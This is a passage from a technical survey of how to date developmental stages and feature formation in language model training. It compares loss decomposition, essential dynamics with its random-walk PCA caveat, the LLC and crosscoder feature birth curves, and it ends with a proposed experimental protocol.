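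In the language model, the loss fell by about 0.43 per doubling of the training step in stage LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, so its plot against the logarithm of the step is nearly straight through the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500. The loss fell more slowly in LM5, by 0.22 per doubling, but that is an average over 33,000 steps and doesn't locate a boundary. Averages over whole stages could also hide a small bump like the one Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed. Such a bump can date one change, but it would leave most of the other boundaries undetected.

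### Splitting the loss by direction and by token

The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), looks for drops that the average loss conceals. It divides the change in loss among individual tokens and among directions in weight space:

1. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.
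2. For each token and direction, they multiply the slope of the token's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it between two checkpoints. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.1, the movement lowered the token's loss by about 0.2. A further term corrects for curvature.
3. They add up these changes over training, which gives a projected loss curve for every combination of token and direction.
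4. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over training, because the weights mostly oscillate there. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose projected loss rose.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining tokens with similar curves. It treats each direction separately, so the same token can belong to several groups.

To date a breakthrough, they compare the change in a curve over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps, and choose the step where the difference is largest. They call a group's breakthrough hidden if its average date falls after the ordinary loss has flattened. When the published formula is used to date stage boundaries on a falling curve, it marks the end of the drop, not the start. It also gives a date for any curve, however gradual, so a date doesn't show that the change was sudden.

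### What POLCA found

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps and followed the loss on 5,000 output digits, some of which depend on a carry from the column to their right. They wanted to know whether any group would consist mostly of digits that depend on a carry, although the method has no information about carrying.

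| How the loss was split | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not split by direction | 51% | 0% |
| By individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, steepest-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

In random sums, the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry a little less than half the time, so 51% is close to chance. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because it takes the best of many groups, but luck can't explain a purity of 97% when every group has at least 150 digits. Random directions also gave fairly pure groups. The steepest directions helped most in finding late changes. After step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, 36% of the groups had a breakthrough.

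The second test used a language model with about 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Filtering left 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curves for noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved opposite to those for similar phrases in lists. Groups based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

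This second result is harder to assess than the first. The researchers could check the arithmetic groups against known carries, but they labelled the Wikipedia groups from parts of speech and then refined the labels by hand. A label counted as simple if at most two parts of speech covered 70% of the group, a threshold that common categories such as nouns could meet fairly easily. The comparison with random directions covers only the arithmetic model.

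POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints, because its estimates rely on the loss changing simply between checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues used one every 200 steps for the language model, whereas most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Computing the directions also takes a lot of compute for large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest directions that need less, but the random ones in the table revealed few late breakthroughs. A direction in weight space may also mix several concepts, as single neurons do.

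### Essential dynamics step by step

Essential dynamics leaves the loss aside and follows the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues took the name from studies of how proteins move, and their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of probe inputs and keep it fixed.
2. Run each checkpoint on all the probe inputs and write its outputs as one long list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 5,000, a probe text of 1,000 tokens gives 5 million numbers per checkpoint.
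3. Put the lists side by side in a table and apply principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the direction in which the lists vary most over training, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
4. Keep the first three components, so that each checkpoint becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and smooth the points into a curve.
5. Plot the curve for each pair of components and look for turning points. These can be cusps, where the curve stops and turns sharply, or vertices, where it briefly follows a circle.
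6. Keep a turning point only if it appears at the same step in all three plots, with matching coordinates.

For example, the curve y = 1 − x² has a vertex at its top, where the best-fitting circle has centre (0, ½) and radius ½. At x = 0.1, the curve is 0.5001 from that centre. Several neighbouring points therefore have almost the same best-fitting circle, and these overlapping circles stand out on a plot.

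A turning point that passes the last step is called a form. Its centre is a set of outputs that the model circles for a while but may never produce. Researchers can examine these outputs as they would a model's predictions.

### What the turning points matched

In the 2024 version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues used forms to corroborate the boundaries they had found with the LLC. The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, near the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. Their centres corresponded to the start of a new word, where the next token begins with a space, and to the induction pattern. No form appeared near the boundaries at 900 and 8,500.

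The regression model had forms at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The paper matched the first three to the stage boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. The first form came at two and a half times the step of its boundary, and the next two came about 15% early. The form at 168,900 lies inside stage LR4 and may mark a smaller stage within it. The 2025 version of the paper relies on the LLC alone.

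Olsson and colleagues had already plotted such trajectories for larger models, transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They saw a turn that Hoogland and colleagues later identified as part of the language model's earlier form. With few checkpoints, the turn appears as a sharp corner, and the circle can't be seen.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applies essential dynamics to many models at once. The transformers all solve regression problems but differ in how many distinct problems they were trained on. The study stacks the outputs of all the models at all checkpoints in one table, so every model traces a curve in the same space. Predictors with a known formula appear as fixed points in that space. Some of the models first move towards ridge regression, which works on new problems, and later away from it as they specialise in the problems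 they were trained on. This gives more information than a turning point alone, because the fixed points show which solution a model is approaching.

### Turning points from a random walk

The main objection is that PCA finds smooth, turning curves even in a random walk, where each step is pure noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves this for walks with many steps and many more dimensions than steps. The k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Along the k-th component, the walk's position at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n).

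This happens because each position in a random walk is the sum of all the steps so far, so neighbouring positions are similar. The leading principal components are therefore slow waves, with the first completing half a wave over the walk and the second a full wave. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola whose turning point lies exactly halfway through the walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely.

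During training, the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, but this doesn't necessarily remove the effect. If each step of a random walk also moves it 1% of the way back to a minimum, it still begins like a free walk, then settles about seven typical steps from the minimum and wanders there. A steady drift in one direction changes only the first component, and the others still look like those of a random walk. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, and in a simpler linear model, the variance shares of the weights during training resembled those of a random walk with drift.

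The language model's first three principal components account for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, nearly the same shares as for a random walk. The regression model's shares, 65%, 8% and 5%, differ more from those of a random walk. A high share of variance in a few components is therefore not evidence that development is simple.

### Controls for the random-walk effect

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* acknowledges the objection and, because of it, requires turning points to agree across plots. This requirement works for an ideal random walk, because halfway through the walk the curve turns in the plot of the first two components but runs straight through its centre in the plot of the first and third. Real trajectories are noisier, though, and smoothing and uneven checkpoint spacing can change their shape, so the requirement alone may not be enough.

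A better control than repeating the analysis with other seeds is to simulate many random walks with the same number of checkpoints as the real run, the same distances between neighbouring checkpoints and, if necessary, a drift. Each walk then gets the same smoothing and search for forms. The real run's forms count as evidence only if the simulated walks rarely produce as many, or rarely produce any as close to the LLC boundaries. Other seeds wouldn't rule out a random walk, because all long random walks give nearly the same curves.

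Researchers can also test a turning point by dropping the second half of the checkpoints and repeating the PCA. The cosine formula implies that the turning point of a random walk will move to the middle of the shorter run. A turning point that reflects a real change should stay near the same step.

Hoogland and colleagues used the 61% figure as a benchmark when they applied PCA to their language model's position information, a list of numbers for each position in the text. The results also showed the curves expected of a random walk, but the first component's share of the variance reached 94% at step 6,400, so they concluded that the lists lay along a possibly curved line. The benchmark supports real structure only if the share differs clearly from that of a random walk, and for the language model's outputs it doesn't.

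*Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks training into a small number of movements of the weights. As a control, it randomly reassigns the weights' coordinates and flips their signs, which preserves the length of each movement and the angles between them. The variance shares in PCA depend only on these lengths and angles, so they would stay the same. In small image networks, however, the shuffled movements failed to reproduce how the output had changed, with an R² of −0.64, which is worse than always predicting the average. A control like this can show whether the particular directions matter, but not whether a turning point matters.

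### Comparing the three signals

| Signal | Extra cost | Resolution in time | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | None | Every training step | Small or overlapping changes; simplifications that barely change the loss |
| Essential dynamics | One pass over the probe inputs per checkpoint | Checkpoint spacing, after smoothing | Internal changes that don't affect the outputs; changes on text unlike the probe inputs |
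| LLC | Thousands of sampling steps per checkpoint | Checkpoint spacing, after smoothing | Changes smaller than the estimation noise; changes that alter degeneracy very little |

Storage is the main resource that essential dynamics requires. For a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such as Pythia, outputs for 1,000 probe tokens at all 154 checkpoints take up about 31 gigabytes. PCA uses only the inner products between pairs of checkpoints, a 154-by-154 table, so a program can load two checkpoints' outputs at a time.

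Stage boundaries may not be comparable between trajectories with different checkpoint spacing. When *Mode Dynamics* reduced the spacing from 1,000 steps to 100 for one small model that learned an induction task, the effective number of movements rose only from 2 to 3 on average, but the leading directions shifted.

Essential dynamics makes no assumption about the loss landscape, so it avoids the theoretical problem that the LLC is defined only at a minimum. But it can detect only changes that appear in the model's outputs. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the early preparation of the induction heads came well before any measurable change in the outputs, so no choice of probe inputs would have revealed it.

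For a large model, one could use the loss and essential dynamics to choose candidate intervals and estimate the LLC only at the checkpoints around them. This would avoid most of the sampling but miss any boundary that appears only in the LLC. In the small language model, it would probably have missed the boundary at step 8,500, where the loss curve shows no break and no form appears in essential dynamics.

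## Measuring when features form across checkpoints

A feature birth curve shows how many features form in each interval of training. To draw one, we need a way to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints, a threshold for counting it as present, and a unit of time. Each of these choices can move the peaks of the curve, and flaws in the feature dictionary can create false peaks.

### The checkpoint crosscoder

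The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues comes down to two equations and a training objective. Let aₜ(x) be one layer's activations at checkpoint t for a token x. The encoder combines all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

Eₜ is a matrix of weights for checkpoint t, b is a list of offsets, and σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder for checkpoint t then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations:

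âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

Column i of the matrix Dₜ is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint t. Its length, |dᵢₜ|, is the decoder norm. Training the crosscoder minimises

Σₜ |aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)|² + α · Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) · |dᵢₜ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, where Ω is an increasing function and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies to strength times decoder norm. If it applied to strength alone, the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, without changing the reconstruction.

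Under this objective, the decoder norm falls to near zero where a feature is absent. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on some tokens, and the model at a given checkpoint represents it there with a vector of length v. If the decoder vector has the right direction and length r, the feature adds an error of (v − r)² and, in the simplest version of the objective, a penalty of αr. The total is smallest at r = v − α/2, or at r = 0 if v is less than α/2. Where the feature is absent, v is 0, so any positive length increases both terms and training shrinks the vector. With an α of 0.3, a feature of length 1 gets a norm of 0.85, while one of length 0.1 gets a norm of 0. A crosscoder can therefore miss a feature's earliest, weakest form and date its formation slightly late.

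Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, so it shrinks strong features less, and that rises steeply for features that are active very often. Their crosscoder treats a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its strength times its norm there exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a strength of 2, the feature is active at checkpoints where its norm is above 0.25. As *Learning to Read Out* explains, a rule based on the shared strength alone would make a feature active at every checkpoint or at none. As a side effect, absent features keep a small positive norm, so counting births requires a cutoff above zero.

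A crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so Ge and colleagues used only some of Pythia's, taking all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. They trained each on 800 million tokens of activations from a middle layer. For Pythia-160M, the crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

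### Whether the decoder norm measures presence

Ge and colleagues tested the decoder norm with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict whether the feature was active on a token, using only that checkpoint's activations. A low error means the checkpoint represents the feature clearly. The correlation between a feature's probe error and its decoder norm averaged −0.867, so the norm is usually high when the checkpoint represents the feature clearly.

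The standard deviation across features was 0.153. Since no correlation can be below −1, the relationship must be much weaker for some features than the average suggests. The test covered only a small dictionary of 6,144 features. The labels also came from the crosscoder and combine information from all the checkpoints, so the probes show that a checkpoint encodes whatever the crosscoder has grouped together, but not that the model uses it as one feature.

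### From decoder norms to a birth curve

The following procedure turns the norms into a curve:

1. Divide each feature's decoder norms by its largest norm, which gives a presence score between 0 and 1 at each checkpoint.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 0.3, and date the feature's birth to the first checkpoint where its score exceeds it. Set aside features that already exceed it at the first checkpoint.
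3. Count the births in the interval between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. Divide each count by the length of the interval. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, also divide by the total number of births.

The first step is necessary because the scale of a feature's norms is arbitrary. As *Learning to Read Out* points out, multiplying a feature's strengths by a constant and dividing its decoder vectors by the same constant doesn't change the fit. The shape of a norm curve is therefore meaningful, but its height isn't. Ge and colleagues also rescale norms for their plots, and they use a cutoff of 0.3 to measure how long features last. They plot the times at which features peak, not their births.

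When features seem to form fastest depends heavily on how we measure the length of an interval. Suppose 600 features form between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 900 form between steps 10,000 and 20,000. The rate per step is higher in the earlier interval, at 0.6 features against 0.09. But each interval is one doubling of the training step, so the rate per doubling is higher in the later interval, at 900 features against 600.

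Births per step and births per doubling are both valid rates, but they can give very different curves. A steady rate per step becomes a rising rate per doubling, and a steady rate per doubling becomes a steeply falling rate per step. If the same number of features formed in every doubling, the rate per step would be 100 times lower at step 100,000 than at step 1,000 purely because of the unit. The birth curve should at least use the same time axis as the stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues found their boundaries from the slope of the LLC against the logarithm of the step, which corresponds to births per doubling. A burst is more convincing if it appears on both axes. If 3,000 features formed between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the example above, that interval would have the highest rate both per step (1.5) and per doubling (3,000).

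The threshold matters most for features that form gradually. Suppose a feature's presence score rises by the same amount each time the step count doubles, from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 64,000. The score passes 0.3 near step 3,500, 0.5 at step 8,000 and 0.7 near step 18,400. A feature that forms between two consecutive checkpoints has the same birth date under all three thresholds. Repeating the count with several thresholds therefore shows which peaks come from abrupt changes.

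### When features formed in Pythia

In a random sample of features from each model, Ge and colleagues found two main patterns. Initialisation features exist from the start, when the weights are still random. Their norms drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly decline. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later steps.

The same two phases appeared in two other Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, and when the crosscoder's training text came from a different dataset. Pythia's public checkpoints near step 1,000 are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing can't be measured much more precisely. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, however, most features exist from initialisation, so a birth curve would be nearly empty.

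The loss falls quickly before most features begin to form. To find out what the model learns in that period, Ge and colleagues estimated the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens from 10 million tokens of text and compared them with the model's predictions. The gap closed early in training, at about the time the loss approached the lowest value a model could achieve from these frequencies alone. They conclude that the model first learns these frequencies and only then forms features. The timing fits, but the conclusion depends partly on what counts as a feature. A model needs some internal representation to predict token pairs, and the crosscoder probably assigns much of it to the initialisation features.

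Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the activation space the features take up. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is the vector dᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each of five features arranged in a pentagon has 2/5, so together they fill their two dimensions exactly. In both Pythia models, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. It reached about 70% of the available dimensions in the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compresses the initialisation features to make room for new ones. The total also depends on the dictionary, and it was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because that crosscoder had too few features for such a large model.

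Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, which complicates the idea that each small drop in the loss corresponds to some features forming suddenly. Once formed, most features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is a share of checkpoints rather than training steps, and most of the checkpoints come early in training. For example, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%.

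More complex features tended to form later. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with when the features peaked, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

The pattern is clearer in Pythia-6.9B, where previous-token features formed well before induction features. Ge and colleagues identified both kinds by applying fixed rules to the 20 texts on which each feature was most active. A feature counted as a previous-token feature if the token before the active one was the same at least 80% of the time, while the active token itself varied. It counted as an induction feature if it was active on the first token of a pair when the pair was repeated, but not when the pair first appeared. Context-sensitive features, which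 are active throughout particular kinds of passage, formed late, like the induction features.

### Matching separate dictionaries

The alternative to a crosscoder is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They studied four layers of each model. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, their method works as follows:

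1. Run the SAEs of both checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and record how strongly each feature responds to each token.
2. Keep only features that are active on at least 0.5% of the tokens.
3. Calculate the correlation between every feature at the earlier checkpoint and every feature at the later one.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and discard pairs with a correlation below 0.5.
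5. Count unmatched features at the later checkpoint as births and unmatched features at the earlier one as deaths.

Like a crosscoder, this method can recognise a feature whose direction has changed. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. At step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Matching features by direction would have counted many of them as new.

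A chain of matches can still drift. If a feature has a correlation of 0.7 with its match at the next checkpoint, and that match has a correlation of 0.7 with its own, the first and last features could be uncorrelated. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it uses the same feature activations for every checkpoint. However, adding a checkpoint means retraining the whole crosscoder, while matching requires only one more SAE.

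Stecher and colleagues report that the birth rate per step was about 40 times higher in the first 1% of training than afterwards. They count each birth once for every token on which the new feature is active. The published counts allow a comparison of both time axes:

| Steps | Births, 160M | Per step | Per doubling | Births, 410M | Per step | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 | – | 1,414,000 | 1,414 | – |
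| 1,000–10,000 | 154,000 | 17 | 46,000 | 287,000 | 32 | 86,000 |
| 10,000–143,000 | 91,000 | 0.7 | 24,000 | 82,000 | 0.6 | 21,000 |

From the first interval to the second, the rate of feature births per step falls by a factor of 75 in the smaller model and 44 in the larger one. Part of this drop comes from the checkpoint spacing, because each interval has a single comparison between two checkpoints but the second is nine times as long. The same number of births in both would therefore look like a ninefold drop. The number of births fell by a factor of 8 in the smaller model and 5 in the larger one, so the slowdown is real but much smaller than the drop in the rate.

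The choice of axis matters even more after step 1,000. In the smaller model, the rate per step falls by a factor of 25 between the last two intervals, while the rate per doubling of the step count only halves. The first interval has no rate per doubling because it starts at step 0.

Counting by token also gives more weight to broad features. A new feature active on 5% of the tokens adds ten times as many births as one active on 0.5%. Features rarer than that don't count, and only about 800 of the 49,152 entries in a typical SAE for Pythia-160M met this cutoff. The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues has no such cutoff, so the two studies describe different populations of features.

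With so few checkpoints, the method can't show what happened within each interval. Steps 1,000 to 10,000 form a single interval, so a burst lasting 500 steps would look the same as steady growth over 9,000. In Ge and colleagues' results, nearly all the previous-token features had formed by about step 5,000, so they would fall into this interval. The method would also miss a feature that formed at step 2,000 and disappeared by step 8,000.

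The evidence that the long-lived features form early is also weaker than it looks. Stecher and colleagues only counted features that were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, which excludes any that formed after step 40,000. In Pythia-160M, 73% of the features they counted were present by step 1,000. The share rose to 100% when they required stability at all six checkpoints, but only because step 1,000 is one of the six. The 73% is more informative, as is the finding that about a third were already weakly active before training began.

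### Uneven spacing, splitting and migration

After step 47,000, the checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are about 13,700 steps apart, so births there can only be dated roughly. Measuring births per doubling of training steps gives noisy rates in some early intervals, because they are very short on that scale. Steps 8,000 to 9,000 span only 0.17 of a doubling, so 10 births there give a rate of 59 per doubling, and 15 give 88. Merging short intervals until each contains a reasonable number of births reduces this noise. Ge and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on every other checkpoint and found the same overall pattern, with less detail in time.

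The norms also depend on the rest of the activations. Ge and colleagues rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same average length. In the GPT-2 model, information about token positions dominated the activations early in training, so features that had existed from the start had low norms at first and peaked later. Dividing each feature's norms by their maximum could make some of these features seem to be born later than they were, so it's worth checking whether features that seem to be born in a burst already had a small but clear norm at step 0.

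A crosscoder can also split one feature into several that exist at different times. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that were active on long passages of repeated text and contributed to induction. Each appeared and disappeared suddenly, and no two existed at the same time. They would appear as three births on a birth curve, although the model probably kept a single ability and gradually refined when it applied.

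This feature split into more versions as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 features, though after step 2,000 nearly every checkpoint had exactly one active version. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. To correct for it, researchers could group features that have similar directions and are active in successive periods, then count only the first appearance of each group. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 that Ge and colleagues used to find similar features is a reasonable starting point.

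*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) trained SAEs at each checkpoint and layer of image-recognition transformers and found that some features move between layers during training. If language models behave the same way, a feature that seems to form in a middle layer could have moved there from another layer. Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder on each layer of Pythia-160M, and these crosscoders don't share features, so they can't directly show whether a feature has moved. Before calling a feature new, researchers could check whether any feature in a neighbouring layer was already active on the same tokens.

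### Unstable dictionaries and random baselines

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which is a serious problem for methods that match separate SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder both best matched the same reference feature, with cosine similarities above a threshold. Their test cases included layer 6 of Pythia-160M, where Ge and colleagues also worked.

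| SAE type | Training tokens | Recovered at 0.3 | Recovered at 0.5 | Recovered at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 48% | 30% | 24% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 66% | 42% | 32% |

Every comparison used the same language model, so none of the missing features are due to a change in the model. If these SAEs had come from two checkpoints, a strict matching rule would have counted most features as having disappeared or newly formed.

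The SAEs of Stecher and colleagues may be especially vulnerable because they trained on only about 256,000 tokens (4,000 steps on batches of 64 activations), a twentieth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Matching by activation is probably more forgiving than matching by direction, so the percentages in the table don't carry over directly. Stecher and colleagues also repeated their analysis with other random initialisations and with a larger training budget. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% between initialisations, so the total is fairly stable, but different runs may still find different features.

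The best way to measure false feature births is to train two SAEs with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match their features by the usual rule. The model is the same, so every birth found is false, and the number of them gives a baseline for comparisons between different checkpoints. The corresponding test for a crosscoder is to train it several times and compare the birth curves. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which features that changed with the seed still clustered in reproducible groups of directions, so a curve that counts such groups might be more stable than one that counts single features.

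Good scores on standard evaluations don't rule out these problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. A birth curve from such a dictionary would miss a burst of rare features.

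In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on real activations, SAEs whose decoder directions stayed close to their random starting points scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). An intelligible label is therefore weak evidence that the model formed that particular feature. They didn't test crosscoders, but researchers could adapt their approach as a control by fixing a crosscoder's decoder directions at random and training only their lengths and the encoder. If its birth curve had the same peaks as the original crosscoder's, the peaks would reflect a general change in the activations rather than the formation of specific features.

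### Features of the unembedding

*Learning to Read Out* applies the same crosscoder design to weights instead of activations. The unembedding has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the study fits a single dictionary to all the rows across 32 checkpoints. This requires no text because the weights are already in the checkpoints. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe.

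To avoid relying on births alone, the study combines six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in decoder norm and the rotation of decoder directions, into a score that is high only when several of them change together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the period when emergent features began to form in the middle layers that Ge and colleagues studied. The peak stood out against controls that shifted each of the six measures in time independently. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak did not clearly stand out from the controls.

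The timing was more consistent across dictionaries than the description of individual features. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window and the other gave the one next to it. But the main dictionary for Pythia-1B had 24% of its features classified as appearing early and then fading, compared with 0.02% for a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. Whether a feature seems to appear or fade can therefore depend on which checkpoints the dictionary includes. Measures of change that don't use a dictionary show the largest change slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

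The unembedding results also affect how we date abilities. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the final activations classified a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Most emergent features in a middle layer begin to form later than this. The two measurements come from different layers, but together they suggest that a birth curve doesn't capture everything a model has learned to represent.

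When features form also depends on how the model is trained. *Learning to Read Out* trained several small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. The typical peak of the unembedding's features came at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same. Each model had only one training run, but the result suggests that a burst of features at a given step may partly reflect the optimiser's settings.

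## Testing whether stage boundaries and feature bursts coincide

The protocol in this section is a proposal, because no published study appears to have run both methods on one language model. Its rules for scoring agreement come from time-series research that compares events such as floods and epidemics, and nobody seems to have applied them to neural network training.

### Designing the run

The two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues is a good place to start. They have already located its boundaries from plateaus in the LLC curve, it trains in about six hours, and its activations have only 256 dimensions. The run would have five steps:

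1. Train six copies of the model with different seeds. Use one as a pilot and the other five for the test.
2. Save a checkpoint every 0.02 decades, where a decade is a tenfold increase in the training step. Each checkpoint then comes about 5% later than the one before, and the range from step 100 to step 50,000 takes 136 checkpoints.
3. Set aside one sample of the training text, and use it for both the SGLD batches and the crosscoder's activations.
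4. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint, and train a crosscoder on each layer over the same checkpoints. Train each crosscoder twice, with different seeds.
5. Choose all thresholds on the pilot run, write them down, and leave them unchanged for the other five runs.

Training several seeds and fitting a crosscoder to each layer have direct precedents, but using the same text and log-spaced checkpoints for both measures, and running a separate pilot, are proposals. The shared text matters because both measurements depend on it. If the LLC were estimated on web pages and the crosscoder fitted on code, a burst of code features might have no matching boundary only because the LLC estimate included little code.

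The thresholds include the smoothing and tolerance for the LLC curve, the score at which a feature counts as born, what counts as a burst, and how close two events must be to count as simultaneous. A small change in any of them can create or remove a match. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, warns against testing significance on the same data used to choose the measure of association, which is the reason for the pilot.

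The person marking the bursts should also not see the LLC curve. For *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) had five people mark abrupt changes in 37 real time series. They hid the dates, values and names of the series so that nobody could place a change at, say, the 2008 financial crisis from memory. They also criticise the common practice in their field of running a detection algorithm and then arguing that its results match known events. Someone who knows that induction heads form around step 8,500 could likewise argue that a burst in a birth curve matches that event.

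Feature births generally decline over training, so bursts should be measured against a baseline that follows this decline. One option, proposed here, is to compare the birth rate in each interval with the average rate over the half-decades before and after it. An interval is part of a burst if its rate is at least twice that average in both crosscoders for the layer. Neighbouring intervals that qualify form one burst, dated to the step by which half of its features were born. The factor of two is arbitrary, and a better one may emerge from the pilot run.

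### The resolution limit in Pythia

Pythia's public checkpoints can't support this test early in training. Ge and colleagues found a turning point near step 1,000, which may well lie between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. That gap spans 0.29 decades, and no method applied to these checkpoints can locate the turning point within it.

Suppose a Pythia model had a stage boundary at step 900, as the small language model did, and we counted any burst within 0.1 decades of it as a match. Matching bursts would lie between steps 715 and 1,133. If we knew only that a burst happened between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, it would be about equally likely to be inside or outside this window, assuming all positions on the log scale are equally likely. The boundary would be just as uncertain, because we could also measure the LLC only at the two ends of that interval.

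The problem disappears later in training. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 onwards, so the gaps fall below 0.1 decades at about step 4,000 and below 0.02 at about step 21,000. The public checkpoints are close enough together to test whether a stage boundary and a feature burst coincide at step 30,000, but not at step 900. Testing for a coincidence that early would take a new training run with more frequent checkpoints.

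### Where to spend a limited number of checkpoints

A crosscoder's memory use grows with the number of checkpoints. For the small language model, a dictionary of 4,096 features over 136 checkpoints has about 285 million weights per layer, which fits easily on one GPU.

For larger models, memory quickly becomes the main constraint. In the largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, each checkpoint added 151 million weights, nearly as many as the language model has, so their 32 checkpoints required 4.8 billion. A checkpoint every 0.02 decades from step 100 to step 143,000 would require 159 checkpoints and 24 billion weights, or about 96 gigabytes. Ge and colleagues split the checkpoints among several processes, which divides the memory between machines but doesn't reduce the total.

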